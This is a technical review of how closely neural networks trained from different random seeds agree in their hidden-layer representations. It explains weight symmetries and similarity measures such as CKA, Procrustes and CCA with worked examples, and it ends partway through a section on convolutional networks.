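# Random Weight Initialization and Learned Representations: How Far Trained Networks Agree Across Seeds, by Architecture

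## What a random seed changes in a neural network

A neural network uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples. Two networks with the same design, data and training procedure but different random starting weights usually end up about equally accurate. However, their final weights differ, and it is not obvious whether they reach their answers in the same way.

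*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four image classifiers trained from different random seeds. All four had a design adapted from AlexNet, a vision network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Their accuracies on held-out images were nearly identical (58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent), but their internal units matched only in part. Many first-layer units in one network had a counterpart in another with a correlation near 1, while for other units in that layer the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3.

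Networks trained from different seeds usually reach nearly the same accuracy. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and got accuracies between 89.01 and 90.83 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Networks with the same accuracy can still give different answers. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, used a 14-layer network that classified about 90 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Two copies with different starting weights disagreed on an average of 10.7 percent of the test images. Each copy was wrong on about a tenth of the images, so the two must have given the same wrong answer on fewer than half of their errors.

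### Hidden layers and their representations

The layers between a network's input and its output are called hidden layers, and each consists of units. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Recording the activations of a 96-unit layer for 1,000 images produces a table with 1,000 rows, one per image, and 96 columns, one per unit. This table is the layer's representation of those images. Agreement across seeds means the similarity between two such tables, taken from the same layer of two networks that differ only in seed, and it always depends on how similarity is measured.

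### Why the starting weights are random, and what else a seed sets

If every weight in a layer started at the same constant, and likewise every weight leading out of it, all the layer's units would compute the same activation and receive the same correction at each training step. They would stay identical, and the layer would behave as if it had a single unit. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that gradient descent, the usual training method, never breaks this symmetry by itself. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, would break it. Random starting weights avoid the problem. Designers choose the spread of the random values so that signals neither explode nor fade as they pass through the layers, but chance decides which unit gets which values.

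A network's initialization is the set of weights it has before training. A computer draws these weights from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. Unless a programmer seeds them separately, one seed also fixes the order of the training examples, the random crops and flips that vary the images (augmentation), and which units dropout turns off.

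Studies differ in what they vary when they change the seed. In Picard's experiments, each seed changed all the random factors together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a language-model study, used separate seeds for initialization and data order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed controlled initialization and dropout but was not passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all runs in a group saw the examples in the same order. These differences matter for any claim about initialization alone, even though Summers and Dinneen found that varying any single source of randomness produced about as much variation as varying all of them together.

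Networks trained with the same seed can still differ, because graphics processors often run operations in a way that gives slightly different results each time. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003 percent in one operation. Setting a seed does not control this variation. Programmers can switch it off, but doing so slows the computation. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with every other source of randomness fixed gave identical predictions on ordinary processors, while on graphics processors their weights diverged within 100 steps.

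### Why a comparison of raw weights says little

The obvious way to compare two trained networks is weight by weight. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show why this fails. Its units use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- output = 3h₁ − h₂

For the input (1, 1) the hidden activations are (1, 2) and the output is 1. Now exchange the two hidden units, and exchange the output weights to match:

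- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- output = −h₁ + 3h₂

The activations become (2, 1) and the output is still 1. The output stays the same for every other input too, since the network adds the same two terms in a different order, yet all six weights have changed. Averaging the two versions weight by weight turns both hidden units into ReLU(1.5x₁), sets both output weights to 1, and raises the output for (1, 1) to 3.

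The general argument takes one line, which *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) sets out for a network without biases. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices before and after the hidden layer, σ the nonlinear function, and P a matrix that reorders units. Then

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step works because σ applies the same function to each unit separately, and the second because Pᵀ undoes P. Reordering the units in a hidden layer therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and each further hidden layer multiplies the count by its own number of orderings.

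ReLU networks have a second symmetry, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes for each unit. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged.

A permutation reorders the columns of the representation, and a rescaling stretches them. A comparison of representations must therefore at least ignore column order, or first look for the best matching of columns, as Li and colleagues did. The symmetry does not show that separately trained networks are reorderings of one another. Exact reorderings would give the same answer to every image, and Summers and Dinneen's networks did not.

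### Same information, same geometry, same units

"The same representation" can mean at least three things. In the loosest sense, two layers hold the same information, so anything that can be recovered from the first can be recovered from the second. Researchers usually test a narrower version, in which weighted sums of one layer's activations, plus constants, must reproduce the other layer's activations. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) calls this narrower version weak alignment.

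A stricter standard for agreement requires two networks to represent inputs with the same geometry. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines geometry by the distances between the activation patterns for all pairs of inputs. Two images that lie close together in one network must then lie close together in the other. The strictest standard requires each unit in one network to have a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs.

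The table below shows how three images, P, Q and R, activate a two-unit layer A and three altered versions of it. The activations of A's units are a and b.

| Layer | P | Q | R | Distance P–Q | Distance P–R | In common with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | – |
| A after a swap of its units | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | units, geometry, information |
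| A after a 45° rotation | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) | 1 | 2 | geometry, information |
| A after mixing into 3a + b and 3a − b | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (2, −2) | 4.2 | 2.8 | information |

After the rotation, both units respond to Q instead of only one, but no distance has changed. After the uneven mixing, P's nearest neighbor is R instead of Q, although simple arithmetic still recovers a and b. Kriegeskorte and Wei state the general principle that the units' responses determine the geometry and the geometry determines what a decoder can read out, but different sets of units can produce the same geometry. A study that fits weighted sums and a study that matches single units can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks and both be right.

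The right sense depends on the purpose. Geometry is a natural choice for studying what later layers can use. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) notes that typical geometric measures ignore nearly the same changes, such as rotation and uniform scaling, that leave a linear decoder's accuracy unchanged. However, geometry is too weak a criterion for explaining what a particular unit does.

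Whether trained networks share only a geometry or also their units is an empirical question. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls these possibilities the arbitrary basis hypothesis and the convergent basis hypothesis. Its measurements on a small image network trained from several seeds favored the convergent basis, because the units lined up better before a rotation than after it. Many papers call such shared axes privileged axes. Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment at two neighboring layers forces units to match if the task makes real use of every unit's nonlinearity. Real networks meet such conditions only approximately.

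### How five kinds of network process an input

In a fully connected network, each unit receives every activation from the previous layer. A layer computes h′ = φ(Wh + b), where h is the list of incoming activations, W the weights, b the biases and φ the nonlinear function. An image enters as a list of pixel values, and nothing in the design marks which pixels are neighbors. The representation has one column per unit, and the researcher has no further choice to make in defining it.

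A convolutional network keeps the image as a grid. Each of its units, called channels, applies a small filter of weights, such as 5 by 5, at every position of the grid, so each channel gives many activations per image. The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks had 96 channels, each with a 55 by 55 grid of activations. A researcher can treat positions as extra rows of the representation, as Li and colleagues did, or as extra columns, and the choice can change the score. Residual networks (ResNets), a common type of convolutional network, also add the input of a block of layers to the block's output.

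Graph neural networks take in nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, with a list of features at each node. In one message-passing step, every node sums or averages its neighbors' features and computes new features from the result and its own old ones. All nodes use the same weights. After three steps, a node's features can depend on nodes up to three edges away. The representation has one row per node or, if the network pools its nodes at the end, one row per graph.

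A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a hidden state at each step. In the simplest version, the new state is φ(Ws + Ux + b), where s is the old state and x is the current element. The network uses the same W and U at every step. The representation has a row for each time step of each sequence. Since the state feeds back into itself, one can also compare how it changes over time. Permutation symmetry still holds, but reordering the units reorders both the rows and the columns of W.

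Transformers split the input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and keep a vector for each. Every layer adds its results to these vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the queries Q, keys K and values V are weighted sums of the entries in each token's vector, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one. These proportions determine how much each token takes from the others. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that a head's query coordinates can be mixed in any invertible way, not just reordered, without changing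 the head's output, as long as the keys are changed to compensate.

### Why the answer matters for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what the parts of a trained network do, often by studying a single trained copy. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the hope behind this as a claim they called universality, that analogous features, and analogous circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. They wrote that researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if the strongest form of the claim held, but would have to concentrate on a handful of important models if it were mostly false. They thought the claim was likely true but described their evidence as anecdotal. It consisted mainly of curve detectors and a few other simple features that recurred in several vision networks.

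Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. The models' predictions seem to depend largely on that small share. In a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), switching off the remaining neurons changed the predictions very little.

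Larger parts of a network, such as attention heads, also vary with the seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models many times and matched each attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of the other runs. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of attention patterns fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream varied less between runs.

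How far a finding carries over to other seeds therefore depends on how one states it. Trott (2025) observes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 4 of layer 3 to do the same thing in another run. Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia language models. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their location varied considerably more than their timing.

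Interpretability tools have random seeds of their own. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into simpler features, can find substantially different features in the same activations when only the autoencoder's seed changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines this problem. If a feature found in one network does not reappear in a second, the second network may lack it, or the tool may have divided up the activations differently.

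Differences between runs can also have practical effects that ordinary tests miss. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of a set of cities, varying only initialization and data order. The final losses, a measure of prediction error, were within 5 percent of one another. They then trained every model further on a new task that used cities from one region at a time, and tested it on combinations of cities from both regions. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pulling the activations of two poor models toward those of a good one raised their scores to 0.28 and 0.27, while training them to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. Choosing models by loss would have helped little, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did well on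 the new task.

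## How the hidden layers of two networks are compared

*Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021) points out that widely used measures often disagree about networks that differ only in initialization. All the measures start from the same data, two tables with one row per input. Table X contains the first network's representations of n inputs in one layer, and Y contains the second network's representations of the same inputs in the same layer. Researchers usually center both tables first by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Below, X and Y are centered, Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

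### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem of matching units by comparing inputs with inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks, and its linear version became the usual choice. It takes three steps:

1. Center the columns of both tables.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which have n rows and n columns each. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first network's activation patterns for inputs i and j: multiply the two activations of each unit and add up the results.
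3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by a term that gives two proportional matrices a score of 1.

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is, up to a constant factor, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Reordering or rotating a layer's units doesn't change the dot products, and uniform scaling cancels in the division, so none of these changes affects the CKA score, but stretching some units more than others does. The two layers may have different widths because K and L are the same size regardless of width.

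Other versions replace the dot product with another similarity function, such as the RBF kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), which gives more weight to close neighbors as σ shrinks. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the dot product and the RBF kernel in most experiments.

### High CKA from class separation alone

A small example shows what a high score can hide. Four inputs belong to two classes, and each network has two units.

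| Input | Class | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | first | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | second | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| 4 | second | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

Every column already averages zero. In both networks, each input has a dot product of 10 with itself and 8 with the other member of its class. Dot products across classes are either −8 or −10, and the networks differ only in which pairs have which value. For example, the dot product of inputs 1 and 3 is −8 in A and −10 in B. Multiplying the two matrices of dot products entry by entry and adding the results gives 1,296. The squared entries of either matrix sum to 1,312, so linear CKA is 1296/1312 = 0.988.

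The class averages are (3, 0) and (−3, 0) in both networks. Subtracting the class average from each input's pattern makes the first unit zero for every input. The second unit's activations are still (1, −1, 1, −1) in A and (1, −1, −1, 1) in B, and their dot product is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so CKA falls to 0. The two networks have only the separation between classes in common, which shows that class separation alone can produce a high CKA.

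Real networks do not always behave like this. Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for the images of each CIFAR-10 class in a convolutional network and found values similar to those for all images together, so class separation did not account for the high scores. However, in the final pooling layer of another design, two networks shared only about ten dimensions of their activation space, the same as the number of classes. Computing CKA within each class shows whether a late layer's high overall score comes from class separation, which the overall score alone cannot show.

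### Distances and neighbors

Neuroscientists often compare distances instead of dot products. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, computed the distance between the activation patterns of every pair of inputs, which gives 499,500 distances for 1,000 images. Representational consistency is the squared Pearson correlation between the two networks' lists of distances, d_X and d_Y:

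consistency = corr(d_X, d_Y)²

The distance measure determines which differences between networks the score ignores. Euclidean distance ignores rotation, and the correlation step removes uniform scaling. Mehrer and colleagues mostly used correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activation patterns across units. Correlation distance also ignores each pattern's average level and strength, but not every rotation, because a rotation can change a pattern's average over units. In the last layer of one convolutional design, consistency was 0.44 with correlation distance and 0.74 with Euclidean distance. Squaring the correlation also lowers the score, so a consistency of 0.44, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.66, is not directly comparable with unsquared scores.

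A more local measure asks only whether the networks agree about which inputs are neighbors. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, list the k nearest neighbors of each input in both networks and average the shared fraction:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here N_X(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbors in the first network. The score stays the same under any change that leaves these sets intact, including large changes in the distances between far-apart groups. Jaccard similarity, a closely related measure, divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors across both lists.

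### Regression, Procrustes and permutation alignment

Another approach transforms one representation, X, to fit the other, Y, as closely as possible by finding the matrix M that minimizes ‖Y − XM‖². Measures of this kind differ in which matrices they allow. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) treats linear regression, Procrustes alignment and permutation alignment as increasingly strict tests of shared information, shared geometry and shared units, respectively.

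Linear regression allows any M, so it predicts each unit of Y from a weighted sum of X's units. Its score is the fraction of variance explained:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XM‖² / ‖Y‖²

The score for predicting Y from X does not change under any invertible mixing of X's units, but for Y it is unchanged only by rotation and uniform scaling. Predicting X from Y can therefore give a different score, and researchers often average the two.

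Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections. The best one follows from the singular values s₁, s₂, … of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the two tables vary together along matched directions:

min ‖Y − XM‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σ sᵢ

Dividing Σ sᵢ by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖ gives a similarity between 0 and 1 that, like CKA, is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling. The numerator of CKA is Σ sᵢ², which gives more weight to strongly shared directions.

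Permutation alignment allows M only to reorder units. One common score is the average correlation between matched units, where unit j of the first network has unit π(j) as its partner in the second:

score = (1/p) Σⱼ corr(xⱼ, y_π(j))

The matching score ignores the order of the units and, because it uses correlations, each unit's scale. Rotation can change the score, so it can be used to test whether two networks share axes. Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one of two ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and matched the units again. The highest score in any layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58, which agrees with the earlier evidence for shared axes. For layers of unequal width, soft matching lets a unit divide its matching weight among several partners.

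A stricter rule can never improve the fit on the inputs used to find M, but a flexible rule can fit chance patterns in those inputs. When there are as many units as inputs, regression can reach an R² of 1 even for unrelated representations. Kapoor and colleagues therefore fitted M on four-fifths of the inputs, scored it on the rest, and reported the correlation between Y and the transformed X for all three measures.

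Older studies used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones and averages the correlations. SVCCA first drops directions with little variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity. Plain CCA's score doesn't change under any invertible linear mixing of either network's units. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this is too permissive when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because some mixing then turns practically any representation into any other, and all get the same score.

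They also proposed checking whether a measure rates a layer in one network as most similar to the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed. Across ten convolutional networks, linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, regression 45.4 percent, and the CCA measures between 1.4 and 15.1 percent. The result did not carry over to transformers, where all the measures did far better than chance. At one point in each transformer layer, a CCA measure scored 87.8 percent and linear CKA 78.6 percent.

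For the four-input example, the measures range from 0.50 to nearly 1, although the networks share exactly one of their two directions.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Score for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, reordering, uniform scaling | 0.99 |
| Representational consistency, Euclidean distance | rotation, reordering, uniform scaling | 0.98 |
| Neighbor overlap | changes that keep the same neighbors | 1.00 for k = 1, 0.50 for k = 2 |
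| Linear regression | any invertible mixing of X; rotation and uniform scaling of Y | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | rotation, reordering, uniform scaling | 0.90 |
| Permutation, average correlation | reordering, scaling of single units | 0.50 |
| CCA, average correlation | any invertible mixing of X or Y | 0.50 |

### High-variance directions and outliers

CKA and CCA differ so much here because CKA weights directions by their variance. Let λᵢ and uᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, and μⱼ and vⱼ those of L. Each eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs, and its eigenvalue gives the amount of variance along it. Then

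CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²).

In the example, the eigenvalues are 36 and 4 in both networks. The shared direction has nine times the variance of the other direction but 81 times the weight.

Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting on the grounds that networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions, that gradient descent learns fastest along such directions in simple cases, and that the distances between inputs depend mainly on them. The objection is that a low-variance direction can still matter for how the network performs. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier tests in which removing enough low-variance directions made simple classifiers trained on the representation do much worse but hardly changed CKA.

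A few unusual inputs can also dominate the score. Davari and colleagues compared a representation with a copy of itself in which some inputs had moved a distance c in one direction. If S is the set of inputs that stay in place and ρ is their share, at most one half, then as c grows, linear CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean pattern of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D,

where D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² is the effective number of dimensions. The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centering, moving one input away is the same as moving all the others in the opposite direction. In network A of the example, D is 1600/1312 = 1.22, and moving input 1 very far away lowers the CKA between the network and its own altered copy from 1 to 0.37. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier of average size and D = 25, the limit would be about 0.0005.

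Davari and colleagues also tested this on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They shifted part of its last hidden representation in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA with the original dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier classified more than 90 percent of the images correctly in both versions. In another experiment, they trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. They could make all the layers score as similar, or make the grid of scores form a Christmas tree, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9 percent.

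These manipulations show that CKA can change without a matching change in behavior, but not how often ordinary training produces such changes. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some may not occur in many applications. But they also cite work in which a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between late layers of large networks, so the problem is not purely artificial. They recommend using several measures and relating each to the kind of similarity it captures.

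### The number of inputs

Standard CKA is biased upward when a layer has many units and the study uses few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two tables of unrelated random numbers. If both have p columns, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

The expected score is 0.09 with 96 units and 1,000 inputs, but 0.95 with 4,096 units and 200 inputs. The second case is realistic. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a study of methods for tracing where a language model came from, notes that one such method compares models on 200 texts. Activations in real networks are correlated, so the bias is usually smaller than for random numbers, but the formula shows that a high raw score can be weak evidence of similarity.

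Much of the bias comes from the diagonals of K and L. These hold each input's dot product with itself, which is never negative, so they always push the score upward. An unbiased estimator sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the centering. Writing K̃ and L̃ for the matrices without their diagonals, and 1 for a column of ones, it replaces the numerator and both terms of the denominator with

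HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. The resulting debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated data. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used this estimator on small batches of inputs, which avoids storing the activations for a whole dataset.

A shuffled control shows whether the correction has worked. The researcher shuffles the inputs in one table, so that its rows no longer match those in the other, and recomputes the score. Murphy and colleagues did this for recordings of human brain activity and two convolutional networks. For magnetic recordings, standard CKA was the same whether or not the inputs were shuffled, while debiased CKA was zero whenever they were shuffled. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs and layers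 of 1,024 or 2,048 units, and its shuffled scores were at most 0.00054 after debiasing.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) extends the idea to any similarity measure. It shuffles many times, then rescales the real score so that anything below a high percentile of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes a replacement for CKA that first approximates the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which the data are assumed to lie.

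Debiased CKA is still affected by class separation, and its value for the four-input example is still 0.98. It is also still imprecise on small samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that scores between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 ImageNet images for most versions of CKA, but needed 30,000 for an RBF kernel focused on close neighbors.

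### From convolutional maps to tables

Researchers turn each convolutional channel's grid of activations into columns in several ways. Average pooling replaces the grid with its mean, which discards where in the image the channel responded, so a channel with activations 4 and 0 at two positions becomes identical to one with 0 and 4. Taking only the center pixel also leaves one column per channel, but it ignores any part of the image that doesn't affect that pixel. Flattening keeps every position as a separate column, so two networks that detect the same feature one pixel apart can look different.

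The choice also changes the number of columns. The first layer of Li and colleagues' networks has 96 columns after pooling and 290,400 after flattening. With 1,000 images, that increase would raise the expected standard CKA between two sets of unrelated random numbers from 0.09 to nearly 1. Flattening also slows alignment, because part of the computation grows with the cube of the number of columns. Kapoor and colleagues therefore used the center pixel, and cited earlier evidence that the best spatial shift between two networks is usually close to zero.

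### Untrained networks as a baseline

The untrained baseline compares two networks before training to measure directly how much agreement comes from the architecture. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even in a network with random weights. A shuffled control cannot measure this agreement because it removes the correspondence between inputs. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA in the early layers between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and an untrained one, although the two networks' filters looked completely different.

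Training can make networks' hidden layers more or less similar. In convolutional networks that differed only in seed, Kapoor and colleagues found that Procrustes scores rose with training, by an average of 145 percent in the first half of the layers and 494 percent in the second half. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models of different designs on 800 reasoning problems and found that the average linear CKA between models fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training. They conclude that shared features of the transformer design make untrained models similar and that training makes them less similar.

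These results are compatible because they come from different measures, architectures and kinds of pairs. Usama and Chang compared different models, so their figures do not measure agreement across seeds. They also used the standard CKA formula with fewer inputs than these models have units per layer, which may have inflated both scores. But this bias is unlikely to explain why the score was higher before training than after, because the overlap of each problem's five nearest neighbors was also higher before training (0.592) than after (0.435), and chance overlap would be below 0.01.

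Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of model families and found that neighbor overlap between the untrained models correlated with overlap after training, at 0.69 for vision and 0.91 for text. A CKA of 0.8 between two trained networks therefore means little without the score for the same architecture with random weights to compare it with.

### Which measure works best

The most systematic comparison of similarity measures so far found that none was best overall. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Since no one knows the true similarity of two representations, they devised six tests, each with a plausible right answer. In two of them, networks differed only in seed, and a good measure had to give lower similarity to pairs that differed more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three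 others checked whether a measure could distinguish groups of networks trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts or data augmentation. The last checked whether a measure rated layers farther apart within a network as less similar.

CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity did best for vision, and neighbor-based measures did well on graphs. Procrustes alignment was consistently in the top half. Even within one domain, a measure could do well on one test and poorly on another. Among ResNet18 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, CKA perfectly separated those with different levels of label noise, but its correlation with differences in predictions was only 0.30.

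Preprocessing also affected the results. Two of the Procrustes measures differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. On the label-noise test for BERT, a language model, the version without scaling scored 0.86 and the version with scaling scored 0.49, where 1 means perfect separation. The overall strength of the activations evidently carried information about how the networks had learned. Most of the benchmark's tests cover only the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for earlier layers.

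## Fully connected and convolutional networks

In convolutional networks, agreement across seeds is usually highest in the layers nearest the input and tends to fall with depth. How far it falls depends on the measure, the network's design and the test images. Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks that classify photographs, and researchers have compared plain fully connected networks much less often.

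### Single units and groups of units

In 2015, Li and colleagues first tested the strictest standard, that each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. They took two of their AlexNet-type networks and correlated every unit in a layer of one with every unit in the same layer of the other, over the ImageNet validation images. They then paired the units under two rules. One-to-one matching gave each unit a different partner and maximized the sum of the correlations. The looser rule paired each unit with the one it correlated with most, even if another unit had the same partner.

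Both matching rules gave most of the well-matched units the same partner. In the first convolutional layer, 17 percent of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37, 63 and 92 percent in the next three layers, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth. The choice of correlation as the measure does not seem to explain why these units lacked close partners. When Li and colleagues used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

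If a unit has no partner in the other network, that network may lack the feature or spread it over several units. Li and colleagues give the example of one network with six units that respond to faces and another with five. One-to-one matching must then pair one of the six with an almost unrelated unit. To allow for such cases, they predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, predictions that used an average of 4.7 units had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without a penalty and 0.517 under the heaviest penalty. In the second layer, predictions that used an average of 2.5 units were almost as accurate as those that used all 256.

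In the next three layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, with errors between 0.43 and 0.48. This is only weak evidence that the networks differed there. A mild penalty lowered the error in every layer, which suggests that the fits without one were not the best possible. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the fitting procedure might have caused the poor predictions.

They also looked for many-to-many correspondences by clustering the units of both networks together. Some clusters contained unequal numbers of units from the two networks. In one cluster, four units from one network and three from the other all responded to green objects. The researchers concluded that the networks shared small groups of dimensions but divided them among units differently.

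Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned this idea into an exact test. Let z_x be the list of unit x's activations over all inputs. A group of units X in one network matches a group Y in the other if every x in X satisfies

distance(z_x, weighted sums of Y's activations) ≤ ε‖z_x‖

and every unit in Y satisfies the same condition with respect to X. The algorithm starts with all the units in both layers. It repeatedly removes any unit that the other network's remaining units cannot reproduce within the tolerance ε, and the score is the share of units left at the end.

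Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each design on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The designs included VGGs, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and ResNets. Most convolutional layers had very low similarity scores, almost zero in deep networks. Scores were higher near the input and sometimes near the output, where two accurate classifiers must produce similar results. Even in those layers, very few small groups of units matched. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or the test was the wrong measure.

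The test can give a very low score to layers that have a lot in common. With ε = 0.3, the other network must account for at least 91 percent of each unit's squared activation. If it accounted for 90 percent for every unit, the layer would score zero. Removing one unit can also make others fail, because their reconstruction may have depended on it.

Networks look more alike when compared by average fit than by Wang and colleagues' test. In *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) used linear regression to compare the layer before the output in pairs of convolutional networks trained from different random weights. On average, the regression explained 63 to 88 percent of the variance on CIFAR-10, depending on the design, and 54 to 66 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Many units explained this well would still fail that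 test at a tolerance of 0.3. Dong and colleagues read their results as evidence that training for accuracy does not produce a unique representation.

### Corresponding layers

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues argued that earlier work had found little similarity because of the measures it used. Their main evidence was the layer-matching test, which linear CKA passed almost every time on networks based on All-CNN-C, an all-convolutional design. The agreement was confined to high-variance directions, which were far fewer than the units.

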